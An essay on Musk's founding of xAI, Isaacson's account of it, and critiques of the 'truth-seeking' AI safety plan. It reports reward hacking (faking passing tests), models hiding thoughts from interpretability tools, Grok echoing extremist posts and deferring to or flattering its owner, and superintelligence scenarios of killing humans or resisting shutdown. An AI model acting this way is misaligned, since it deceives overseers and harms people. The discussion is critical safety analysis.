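# Walter Isaacson's account of Elon Musk founding xAI and the idea of a truth-seeking AI

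## What Isaacson reports about the founding of xAI

xAI is an artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023, and the maker of the chatbot Grok. Musk, who already ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, presented it as his answer to a danger he had talked about for a decade, that machines more capable than people might end humanity. His remedy was a "truth-seeking" AI, one whose guiding aim is to find out what is true about the universe. The company has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, and since October 2026 its official name has been SpaceX Super Intelligence.

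The best-known account of xAI's founding comes from Walter Isaacson, a former editor of TIME who had earlier written a biography of Steve Jobs. Musk gave Isaacson two years of access for the biography *Elon Musk*, published in September 2023. Its second-to-last chapter, "AI for Humans: X.AI, 2023", is about the new company, which was then a few months old and had no product. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an excerpt adapted for TIME, covers the same material as that chapter and an earlier one on OpenAI. The scenes that follow come from the excerpt, not the book.

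### From DeepMind to the break with OpenAI

Isaacson's account begins in 2012, when Musk met Demis Hassabis at a conference. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind, a company trying to build computers that could learn to think as humans do. When Hassabis visited SpaceX's factory, Musk told him that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, since machines could surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk sat silent for almost a minute. He later put $5 million into DeepMind to watch what it was doing.

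A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and a friend of more than ten years. Page did not share his worry, and the two argued about it at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, which Isaacson dates to 2013. Musk said that without safeguards AI might replace humans or drive them extinct. Page asked why that would matter. He thought that if a machine could be conscious, its consciousness would be worth as much as a person's, and its rise would be the next stage of evolution. He called Musk a "specist", someone biased towards his own species, and Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human.

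They disagreed about whether advanced AI is likely to push people aside, and about whether that would be a loss if something conscious carried on. Better engineering could in principle settle the first question without settling the second, which is about value.

At the end of 2013, Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking over Skype to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder. Musk told him that Google's Larry Page should not control the future of AI. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Page agreed to set up a safety council that included Musk, but it met only once, at SpaceX, and Musk concluded it was worthless. In May 2015, Musk took his fears about AI to President Obama. By Musk's account, Obama understood them but was not going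 to act.

Musk turned next to Sam Altman, a software entrepreneur. At a small dinner in Palo Alto, they decided to found OpenAI, a nonprofit research laboratory that would publish its software for anyone to use. They reasoned that many competing AI systems that kept each other in check would be safer than a few controlled by large corporations. Musk also wanted to tie AI closely to the will of individual people, which became one of the reasons for Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

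Isaacson describes the end of this partnership briefly. Musk wanted to develop AI inside his own companies, and in 2018 he tried to persuade Altman to fold OpenAI into Tesla. The OpenAI team refused. Altman took over as president and started a for-profit arm, which raised money from Microsoft and others. Musk went on with his own projects: Neuralink, the humanoid robot Optimus, a supercomputer called Dojo and self-driving cars.

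By early 2023 ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and Isaacson writes that Musk resented being left out after founding and funding the laboratory. That February Musk summoned Altman to Twitter, which he had bought four months earlier, and told him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. He demanded to know how a nonprofit built on donations could legally become a business that might make millions. Altman tried to show that it was legitimate, said that he held no shares himself, and offered some to Musk. Musk declined and began attacking OpenAI in public.

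### The Austin conversation and the three goals

In March 2023, Musk texted Isaacson that he had things to discuss that could "only be done in person". They met in Austin at the house of Shivon Zilis, a Neuralink executive and the mother of Musk's sixteen-month-old twins. Musk had them leave their phones indoors in case someone used them to listen in, though he later let Isaacson print what he said about AI. Sitting by the pool with Zilis and the twins, Musk asked what could be done to make AI safe.

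Musk reasoned that human intelligence was levelling off, because people were having too few children, while computer intelligence was growing exponentially. He thought machines were also starting to teach themselves and might come to improve their own code. He expected computer intelligence to far exceed human intelligence at some point, which "could happen sooner than we expected". He wondered aloud whether Twitter deserved so much of his time, and said that getting to Mars and making AI safe were more pressing. "That's why I'm starting an AI company," he said.

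Musk told Isaacson he would run it himself, which by Isaacson's count made six companies. He admitted to being far behind OpenAI in chatbots but thought Tesla's work on cars and robots put him ahead in AI that acts in the physical world. To lead the research he personally recruited Igor Babuschkin, formerly of DeepMind, and in April he gave Babuschkin's team three goals:

- a coding assistant, which would complete a programmer's work in any language by predicting what the programmer was trying to do;
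- a chatbot to rival OpenAI's GPT series, with algorithms and training data chosen to keep it politically neutral;
- an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, that would reason and take the pursuit of truth as its guiding principle.

Musk wanted people to be able to tell this third system to build a better rocket engine. He also thought that an AI curious about the universe would probably want to preserve humanity, because humanity is an interesting part of it.

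The first two goals describe products, and close rivals of both already existed. The third is a theory of safety, which differs from the one Musk held in 2015. He had then expected safety to depend on how many AI systems existed and who controlled them. In 2023 he wanted it to depend on what a single system cared about, which he would build.

xAI made its team public on 12 July 2023, when it put up a website. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, counted twelve men on the team including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. Christian Szegedy had spent years at Google as a research scientist. Babuschkin, Zihang Dai, Tony Wu and Toby Pohlen also came from Google. Guodong Zhang and Jimmy Ba came from the University of Toronto. Ba was the best-known of the hires because he had co-written a 2014 paper on "Adam", a method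 for training neural networks, which was then the most-cited paper in the field. The other members were Kyle Kosic, Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen and Greg Yang.

The website also named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of existential danger from AI. That spring, the center had published a warning that the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind signed. Hendrycks's name was the clearest sign at the launch that xAI had any tie to people who study AI risk professionally, though he was only an adviser and Musk ran the company.

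All eleven of Musk's co-founders have left xAI, so he is the only founder still there to carry on whatever he impressed on Babuschkin's team in April 2023. Eight had left by the start of March 2026. Zhang and Dai left early that month, while SpaceX and Tesla were auditing the company, and Nordeen left before the month ended.

### The dates

Isaacson arranges the events by motive, which differs slightly from their order by date. He describes OpenAI's release of GPT-4 and Google's release of its chatbot Bard, then Musk's alarm at both, then his urge to "ride to the rescue". But Musk incorporated the company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, with Jared Birchall, who manages his family office, and GPT-4 came out on 14 March. Musk had no doubt seen it coming, since ChatGPT was already widely used, so the dates don't refute Isaacson's account. Still, the company was incorporated before the competition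 that supposedly prompted it had fully begun, and perhaps before the talk by the pool, which Isaacson dates only to March.

The timing of the open letter is more awkward, because Musk signed it only weeks after registering his own AI company. Later in March, he joined researchers and industry leaders in calling on developers to pause the training of powerful AI models for six months. In April, as Metz and McBride recount, the *Financial Times* reported that he was sounding out investors in Tesla and SpaceX and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project. On 17 April, Fox News aired an interview in which he described a planned chatbot he called TruthGPT. The company formally launched on 12 July, with the stated mission to "understand the true nature of the universe".

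Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, said he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing a letter calling for a pause while speeding up his own effort. Hoffman had co-founded a competing AI company, but his complaint is fair. Musk could have sincerely wanted everyone to stop while preparing for the likelier case that nobody would, but a six-month halt among the leaders would also have benefited a latecomer like him. Isaacson leaves the letter out of the excerpt, which makes Musk's motives look simpler than they were.

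### How far the account holds up

Isaacson was with Musk on the patio in Austin, and his account of Musk's first meeting with Hassabis quotes Hassabis. The sourcing for Musk's quarrel with Page is weaker. Isaacson narrates Page's thoughts as well as his words but includes no response from Page, and the sharpest lines are the ones Musk likes to repeat. Musk is the only source for the Obama meeting.

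Altman is the only critic whose views Isaacson presents in any depth. He felt that Musk had not gone deeply enough into the difficulties of AI safety, a serious criticism of someone founding a company on a theory of it. But he also thought Musk's concern was genuine. "He's a jerk," he told the journalist Kara Swisher, before adding that Musk "does really care" about humanity's future. Altman was a rival whom Musk was attacking at the time, so his remark is better evidence of Musk's sincerity than anything Musk said about himself, though it doesn't show that the plan was sound.

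Several reviewers complained in September 2023 that Isaacson was too close to Musk and too often accepted his version of events. An error that surfaced the same month supported their complaint. Isaacson had written that Musk ordered engineers to switch off his Starlink satellite service near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. After Musk objected that the service had never been on there, Isaacson corrected himself and explained that he had misunderstood their conversations.

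Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in February 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission he had funded with about $38 million in donations. The case, Musk v. Altman, covered much of the OpenAI story and went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

Musk was the first witness, and he told the Page story again. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, he now placed it at a meeting in 2015 and said OpenAI existed because of the insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* gives his sworn wording, that Page said the end of all humans would be fine so long as AI survived. This is much blunter than the remark in Isaacson's account of the party, where Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people.

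The date also affects what the quarrel can explain. If it happened in 2013, before Google bought DeepMind, it explains why Musk fought the purchase, whereas a 2015 quarrel could explain only the founding of OpenAI. They may have had the argument more than once, since Isaacson says Musk raised the subject almost obsessively. The scene is a reasonable source for the gist of the argument, but not for the exact words.

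The evidence supports Isaacson's account of the 2018 break but shows that he left out a lot. OpenAI (2024) published emails and a timeline that, like Isaacson's account, describe Musk pressing for a merger with Tesla in January 2018. The larger fight came in autumn 2017, when Musk and the other founders were negotiating over a for-profit company because they all accepted that a nonprofit could not raise the billions they needed. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and majority owner, and Zilis, his go-between, reported that he would hardly move from a stake of 50 to 60 per cent. Musk registered a company for the purpose that September.

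Musk had wanted a for-profit company with himself in charge. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that Musk stormed out of one meeting after the others refused him absolute control. TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying he feared Musk would hit him. The excerpt, however, gives the impression that Altman introduced the profit motive after Musk left.

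OpenAI is a party to the dispute and chose which documents to publish, but some of them are unflattering to it. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes private notes from November 2017 in which Brockman admitted that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also foresaw that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit. OpenAI replies that Brockman and his colleague Ilya Sutskever never accepted the commitments Musk asked for, so there was no promise to break. Local News Matters (2026) reported from the courtroom that Zilis called the end of the talks a "weird halfway breakup", which probably fits the documents better than the other descriptions. She also conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

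Another problem with the Austin scene is that Isaacson introduces Zilis in the excerpt as Musk's intellectual companion on AI without mentioning her seat on OpenAI's board. She held it from 2020 until 2023, and OpenAI dates her departure to the time when Musk was preparing to launch xAI. Readers would have wanted to know that a current or very recent OpenAI director was present when Musk announced a competitor.

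The reported evidence relates only indirectly to the February 2023 meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, quotes texts from that month in which Altman calls Musk his hero and says how much the public attacks hurt. Musk apologises for the hurt and adds that "the fate of civilization is at stake". These texts closely match Isaacson's portrait of both men. Musk also testified that he had refused equity OpenAI offered him after Microsoft invested, and called the offer a bribe. This fits the offer of shares in Isaacson's account, but does not show that Altman made it at Twitter.

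Musk testified that the way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone out to make money from it. He undercut that position when he acknowledged, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports, that xAI is itself for-profit. xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a kind of business with a social purpose written into its charter, but had dropped that status by May 2024, within three months of Musk's suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

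On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed a three-year limit for suing OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

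The reason for the verdict bears on Isaacson's account, however. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. Documents in the case showed that he had known about the for-profit subsidiary, considered investing in it and declared himself "supportive in spirit". In Isaacson's scene at Twitter in February 2023, Musk calls Altman in to explain the change as if it were new, though he had known about it for years. The difference by then was that OpenAI was winning, and Musk registered xAI a few weeks later.

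## What Musk meant by a truth-seeking AI

Musk has used "truth-seeking" for at least four different qualities in an AI system, and a system can have one of them without the others:

- accuracy, which means holding beliefs that match the facts, with no more confidence than the evidence supports;
- honesty, which means saying what one believes, whether or not it is correct;
- political neutrality, which means not favouring one side in a political dispute;
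- curiosity, which means wanting to find out what one does not yet know.

A model's "beliefs" here are whatever makes it treat claims as true or false. An honest system can have false beliefs, and a system needs accurate beliefs to deceive people reliably. A chatbot that takes the middle position in every dispute will be inaccurate wherever the facts favour one side. A curious system might learn a great deal without telling anyone what it has learned.

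The excerpt from Isaacson's biography contains three of the four. Musk wanted a general intelligence that would pursue truth and "care about understanding the universe", which covers accuracy and implies curiosity. Neutrality appears as a requirement for the chatbot instead. Isaacson also distinguishes two of Musk's fears: that chatbots might be infected by what Musk called the "woke-mind virus", and that self-learning systems might turn hostile to people. The excerpt doesn't mention honesty, in the sense of an AI saying what it believes, although Musk was soon treating that as a matter of safety.

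The excerpt also doesn't include two of Musk's best-known phrases from that year, "TruthGPT" and "maximally curious". Neither appears in the chapter summary in SuperSummary's study guide to the book, *Elon Musk*, but that summary is only two paragraphs long, so it is weak evidence that the full chapter omits them.

### From TruthGPT to "maximally curious"

The idea grew out of a complaint about ChatGPT's refusals. In early February 2023, a Twitter user posted that ChatGPT would not produce a racial slur even in a hypothetical scenario, and Musk replied "Concerning", as Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune. On 17 February he posted "What we need is TruthGPT", which Fortune (2023) later reproduced. ChatGPT's refusal to use the word may have been prissy, but it didn't misreport a fact or a belief.

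Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who often criticises AI companies, told ABC News that year that Musk was right to see unreliable AI as a safety risk. But he thought it was a mistake to tie the question to political correctness. To be credible about truth, he said, "You have to separate the truth from the politics".

In a Fox News interview in April 2023, Musk described TruthGPT to Tucker Carlson as a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would aim to understand the universe (Inquirer Technology, *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI*, 2023). He also complained that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" (Fortune, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'*, 2023). The phrase "maximum truth-seeking AI" also appears in an undated quotation near the end of Isaacson's excerpt, so that quotation probably dates from the same spring. Isaacson's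 version leaves out the name TruthGPT and the criticism of ChatGPT, which makes it read more like a philosophy and less like a pitch for a rival product.

By the launch talk on 14 July, Musk had put curiosity first, saying that the safest AI would be one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). According to xAI's own summary of the talk, reposted on a discussion forum under the title *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, he wanted to minimise the error between what the AI thinks is true and what is actually true. He saw a significant danger in training an AI to be politically correct or to hold back what it thinks is true. xAI would therefore let its AI say what it believed, and he expected criticism for it. He also said that nothing should count as AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question.

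All four notions now appeared in a single talk. Musk hoped that a curious AI would spare humanity, and he had come to treat honesty and neutrality as almost the same thing. He explicitly equated the two in a reply to Altman, warning of the danger of "training AI to be woke – in other words, lie".

A chatbot can be biased without lying. If it were trained mostly on progressive writing, it might treat progressive claims as true and be honest in repeating them. It would be lying only if it had reached some other conclusion and hidden it. The two faults also need different repairs, since better training data might reduce the bias but would do little about a system that conceals its conclusions.

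### The 2026 definition

Musk gave his fullest account of truth-seeking in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Asked how he would keep Grok rigorously truth-seeking as it grew smarter, Musk said it should say things that are "correct, not politically correct". He said Grok's axioms, or starting assumptions, should be as close to true as possible and should not contradict one another, and its conclusions should follow from them "with the right probability".

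The third condition is less precise than it sounds, because a conclusion that follows necessarily doesn't need a probability. Musk presumably meant that confidence should match the evidence, which statisticians call calibration. If a well-calibrated system assigns an 80% probability to each of a hundred claims, about eighty of them should turn out to be true.

This definition of accuracy is sound but incomplete. A system can check its assumptions for contradictions and its inferences for errors, but it needs something outside itself to tell whether the assumptions are true. A consistent set of false beliefs would meet two of the three conditions. Musk's outside check is physics, because a rocket with a design error blows up. He expects future reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, to take place "against reality" in this way.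 That seems right for engines, but no physical test can settle which political camp is more dangerous, and Musk and xAI have repeatedly adjusted Grok over questions like that one.

Patel pressed him on honesty. A system that earns rewards for solving problems can learn reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, it might delete the test that its code was failing and report success. Developers can catch this now, but might not when an AI is designing engines too complicated for people to check. Musk answered that reality is the best verifier. Patel replied that an AI could respect the laws of physics and still deceive people about what it had done.

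Patel had the better argument, since an accurate picture of the world makes a liar more effective. Musk went on to propose "debuggers" that would trace a model's mistake or attempted deception to its origin, down to single artificial neurons if necessary, and he praised Anthropic's work of this kind. In doing so, he conceded much of Patel's point, because developers would hardly need an outside check on honesty if accuracy guaranteed it.

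### HAL 9000 and the danger of lying

Musk also has an argument for honesty that doesn't depend on curiosity. He told Patel that if developers make an AI say things it doesn't believe, or give it incompatible axioms, they can make it "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith and to keep them from learning what it was. In Musk's telling, HAL concluded that it had to take them there dead. He thinks Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel and co-wrote the film, was warning people not to make an AI lie.

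The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things*, found this baffling. He thinks the plot, as Musk tells it, shows an AI giving people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Delivering the astronauts dead satisfies both orders, because nobody specified that they should arrive alive.

The chain of reasoning Musk describes depends on HAL obeying orders literally, but not on HAL lying. If HAL's second order had been to keep the crew's oxygen use below some limit, killing the crew would also have satisfied it, even though nobody had told HAL to deceive anyone. Clarke's novel gives Musk some support, since it traces HAL's breakdown to the strain of concealing the mission's purpose from the crew, but a novel is not evidence about how trained neural networks behave.

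The point about incompatible axioms may come from classical logic, in which any statement follows from a contradiction. But language models don't reason by strict deduction from axioms, and they often give inconsistent answers without doing anything terrible.

A more modest version of Musk's worry is reasonable. Training a model to misreport its conclusions gives it practice at hiding things from people, and it could start doing so in other situations. But the same worry applies to any conclusion a developer imposes, including one that suits the developer's owner.

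### Neutrality

xAI released Grok in November 2023, and Musk advertised it as less "woke" than its competitors. It gave progressive answers on climate change and transgender identity all the same. The research scientist David Rozado put it through the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on a left–right scale and an authoritarian–libertarian one. Grok came out left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT. Musk promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Rozado's test measures neutrality alone, because it records where answers fall on the two scales and not whether they are correct.

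Much of the change since then has come through the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything. In February 2025 users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, attributed the line to one employee whose change was not caught in review. In May xAI added "truth-seeking and neutrality" to Grok's "core beliefs". In June a user complained that Grok was too progressive, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". In July xAI instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect".

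Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler on X (formerly Twitter), calling itself "MechaHitler" and disparaging Jewish surnames. xAI removed the instruction to be politically incorrect and apologised. It said the underlying language model was not at fault and blamed a code update, live for about sixteen hours, that had made Grok prone to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. On 11 July xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July it restored the instruction it had removed.

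xAI's explanation may well be correct, but it doesn't clear the instruction. An order to be politically incorrect isn't an order to be neutral, because it makes an answer more attractive for offending one side. Nor does it help with accuracy. Some offensive claims are true and a great many are false, and the instruction gives a model no way to tell them apart.

In September 2025, The New York Times measured the effect of the changes, using thousands of answers from different versions of Grok. It found that updates had moved Grok to the right on many issues, often towards Musk's views. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok at first answered that it couldn't say without more data. After the July change, it said the left had been. In other new answers, it described the "woke mind virus" as a significant risk and gender identity as "subjective fluff".

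Like Rozado's, this study measures neutrality, so it can't show which version of Grok was closer to the truth. A move to the right could in principle correct an earlier error. The order of events is more damaging, because the Times found that several changes came shortly after Musk had disagreed with an answer. His dislike of a conclusion therefore preceded the new instructions, whereas by his own 2026 definition conclusions are supposed to follow from the axioms.

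After Grok 4 was released on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it often searched X for Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In one case, it displayed a note that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer", although the question had not mentioned him. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what Musk or the company had said. The company rewrote the prompt to say that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

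This explanation undercuts the July 2023 promise to let the AI say what it believes. Grok had no settled beliefs on contested political questions, so it used those of its owner, Musk. The new instruction rules out that source without supplying a better one. It also did not stop Grok from favouring Musk in other ways. In November 2025, users found that Grok praised him extravagantly when asked to compare him with other famous people, and ranked him "the world's top human".

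### Accuracy and honesty

Grok's record on facts is better. The most useful figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions in six fields that an AI wrote from academic and industry sources. A model may answer each question or decline. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. What Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining. A combined index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for refusals.

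Grok 4.7, which xAI released in September 2026, scored 47% on accuracy and 29% on hallucination, according to *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026). Its predecessor, Grok 4.6, scored 48% and 34%. The hallucination score covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, and is the share of those that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, Grok 4.7 would get 47 right, answer about 15 of the other 53 wrongly, and decline about 38. Cross misreads the 29% as meaning that Grok 4.7 produces false information nearly one time in three.

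Grok 4.7 guesses noticeably more than a Grok model from half a year earlier. The Decoder reported that Grok 4.20 set a record in March 2026 by declining to answer 78% of the questions it couldn't get right, for a hallucination rate of 22%. A later version lowered the rate to 17%, then the lowest on Artificial Analysis's list.

The accuracy score measures knowledge. The hallucination rate mostly measures calibration, which Musk's phrase about the right probability also describes. A wrong answer can be a sincere mistake or a bluff, and the test can't distinguish them, so the rate is evidence about honesty only where the model had some sign that it didn't know.

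Grok has made the same kind of mistake in public. After X briefly suspended its account in August 2025, Grok told users it had been suspended for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason. A month later Grok named an innocent Canadian man as the killer of the activist Charlie Kirk, repeating a claim from an account posing as a television station. A test with settled answers doesn't measure this weakness, because the difficulty in breaking news is deciding which sources to trust.

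None of these figures measures the kind of dishonesty Patel asked about, in which a system fakes the result of a task and reports success. AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions, so a model could do well on it and still delete a failing test from a programmer's code.

That kind of dishonesty matters more as Grok takes on longer work. Cross reports that xAI gave Grok 4.7 longer reinforcement learning than Grok 4.6, on harder tasks, and presents it as a model that can work for hours and check its own output. This training rewards solved problems, which is where Patel expected reward hacking to appear, and a model's check of its own work is weak evidence of whether it cheated.

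## Would an AI that wants to understand the universe protect people?

Musk's claim that xAI would make AI safer rests on the idea that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would probably want to preserve humanity. Isaacson quotes him as saying it would do so "because we are an interesting part of the universe". At the launch talk in July 2023, Musk said that to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", as Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (2023).

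Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers can train an AI so that understanding the universe is its real goal.
2. Such an AI would find humanity more interesting than humanity's absence.
3. It would therefore preserve humanity.
4. People would do well under an AI that kept them because they were interesting.
5. The alternative, programming a morality into the AI, is worse.

The first four premises form a chain. Musk told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", which is fair, but the probabilities in a chain multiply. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%. The last premise is a comparison, and Musk falls back on it when the others look weak, saying that curiosity is the best goal he can think of.

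### Giving an AI the goal

Scott Alexander replied three days after the launch talk with *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI curious in the intended sense. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may have the goal they hoped for, or it may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. It may be curious only about things that already exist, and so see no reason to let people have children. Or it may equate interest with mathematical complexity, and so find random noise more interesting than people. The developers couldn't tell these goals apart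 until the AI was powerful enough to act on them.

Alexander says this problem is no worse for xAI than for its rivals, but he thinks Musk's goal makes it harder to practise solving. A company that trains AI to follow orders can sell it for office work and learn from its failures, but it is unclear what office work a maximally curious AI would do. xAI has avoided this difficulty by building Grok, which answers questions and writes code as its rivals do, and is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards it for solving tasks. Experience with Grok is therefore little evidence of how a maximally curious AI would behave.

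Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Alexander in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to seek truth doesn't make it robustly care about truth, and they treat Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as proof that the plan has already gone wrong. The episode is weaker evidence than they suggest, because xAI blamed a code update. It shows that xAI couldn't predict what Grok would do, which is worrying, but not that training had given Grok the wrong goal.

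Musk told Patel that the best check on an AI is to test its work against reality, but that test can show whether an engine works, not what its designer wants. Patel pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists had discovered real physics, and nobody would want them to become more powerful because of it. Musk answered that scientists trapped in a system don't necessarily believe in it. His example was Wernher von Braun, who he said was nearly executed for preferring the moon to weapons. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but he went back to building V-2 missiles after his release. Even if he rejected the regime, his case supports Patel's point, because his understanding of physics didn't protect anyone.

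The "debuggers" Musk proposed for tracing a model's errors are a better answer. A good enough debugger might distinguish an AI that is curious about people from one that wants an empty solar system. Zvi Mowshowitz worries that Musk would also train models against such a tool, which could teach them to hide their thoughts from it.

When Patel asked what Musk was waiting for before expanding this research a hundredfold, Musk began to say that xAI had several hundred people, then broke off to argue that they should be called engineers, not researchers. Mowshowitz reports that the few people at xAI who worked specifically on safety had left by around the same time. An anonymous former employee, who may have had a grudge, told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" there. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" but didn't dispute that the team was gone.

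### The comparison with rocks

The claim that people are interesting is the most plausible part of the argument. According to a transcript of the launch talk on Readwise, Musk said he had seen no evidence of aliens and that it was wise to assume consciousness is extremely rare. He also said the sun may make the Earth uninhabitable in as little as 500 million years, so consciousness had only a limited time to evolve. If humanity is the only example of consciousness within reach, an AI that destroyed it would lose something it could not study anywhere else.

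The AI might still be interested in different things about us than we are. Alexander imagines one that finds fingerprints fascinating and food culture dull, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and feeds people sludge.

But suppose that it does find humanity interesting. It doesn't follow that it would keep humanity alive. Imagine an AI that compares three uses of the Earth, with invented scores for how interesting each would be:

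- bare rocks score 1;
- living humans score 100;
- humans whom the AI has scanned, killed and now runs as simulations score 1,000.

Musk's comparison holds, because 100 is far more than 1, but a maximiser, which picks whatever scores highest, still chooses the simulations. To support his conclusion, Musk would need to show that nothing else the AI could do with the same matter scores above 100.

Alexander predicts roughly this outcome. He expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run mostly crude simulations. It would then lose interest in those too and dismantle the Earth to build a particle accelerator. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection more soberly, arguing that happy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

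Patel asked Musk why the AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn us into. Musk replied that wiping out humanity would only slightly increase the number of robots, all identical, and the AI would never see how humanity might develop. This is a much better argument than the one about rocks. Suppose the AI has spread to a million solar systems, and its simulations there score 1,000 in total. Leaving our solar system alone would reduce that score by about a millionth, or 0.001. If living humans offered anything worth more than 0.001 that the simulations lacked, even a maximiser would spare them.

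However, this only works once the AI has somewhere else to go. While the Earth is all it has, sparing people means giving up 1,000 to keep 100. Living humans would also add less as the AI learned from them, and they might get in its way. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This tendency is called instrumental convergence, and Mowshowitz complains that Musk never explains how his plan deals with it.

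Valuing variety wouldn't give an AI a reason to protect humans either, because the AI could make its robots different from one another, as both Patel and Mowshowitz pointed out. Mowshowitz also noticed that Musk switches between talking about understanding the universe and talking about finding it interesting. Musk said a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go, and Mowshowitz replied that this question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

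These objections assume an AI that maximises a single goal. An AI with moderate curiosity and several other aims might only observe people. But Musk asked for a "maximally curious" AI, so it is fair to judge his plan on that assumption.

### Life as an object of curiosity

An AI that kept humans alive out of curiosity might still treat them badly. Alexander observes that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies seldom fare well. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer and keep the other half happy as a control group. Even experiments that keep their subjects happy eventually end. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

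Shin compares Musk's plan to "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 story in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures forever. But that computer hates people, so it is a poor match for a curious AI. Alexander's fruit flies are a better comparison because the scientists feel no malice toward them.

Musk mostly replies by asserting that the AI would enjoy seeing humanity grow and prosper. Patel pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk said that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but gave them protected zones instead. Chimpanzees are still endangered, and Patel asked whether this was the best humans could hope for. Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it, "that's your daddy".

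With that, Musk abandoned the argument that curiosity would lead an AI to protect people. An AI that looks after people because its maker told it to is following a moral rule, and his plan was supposed to work without one.

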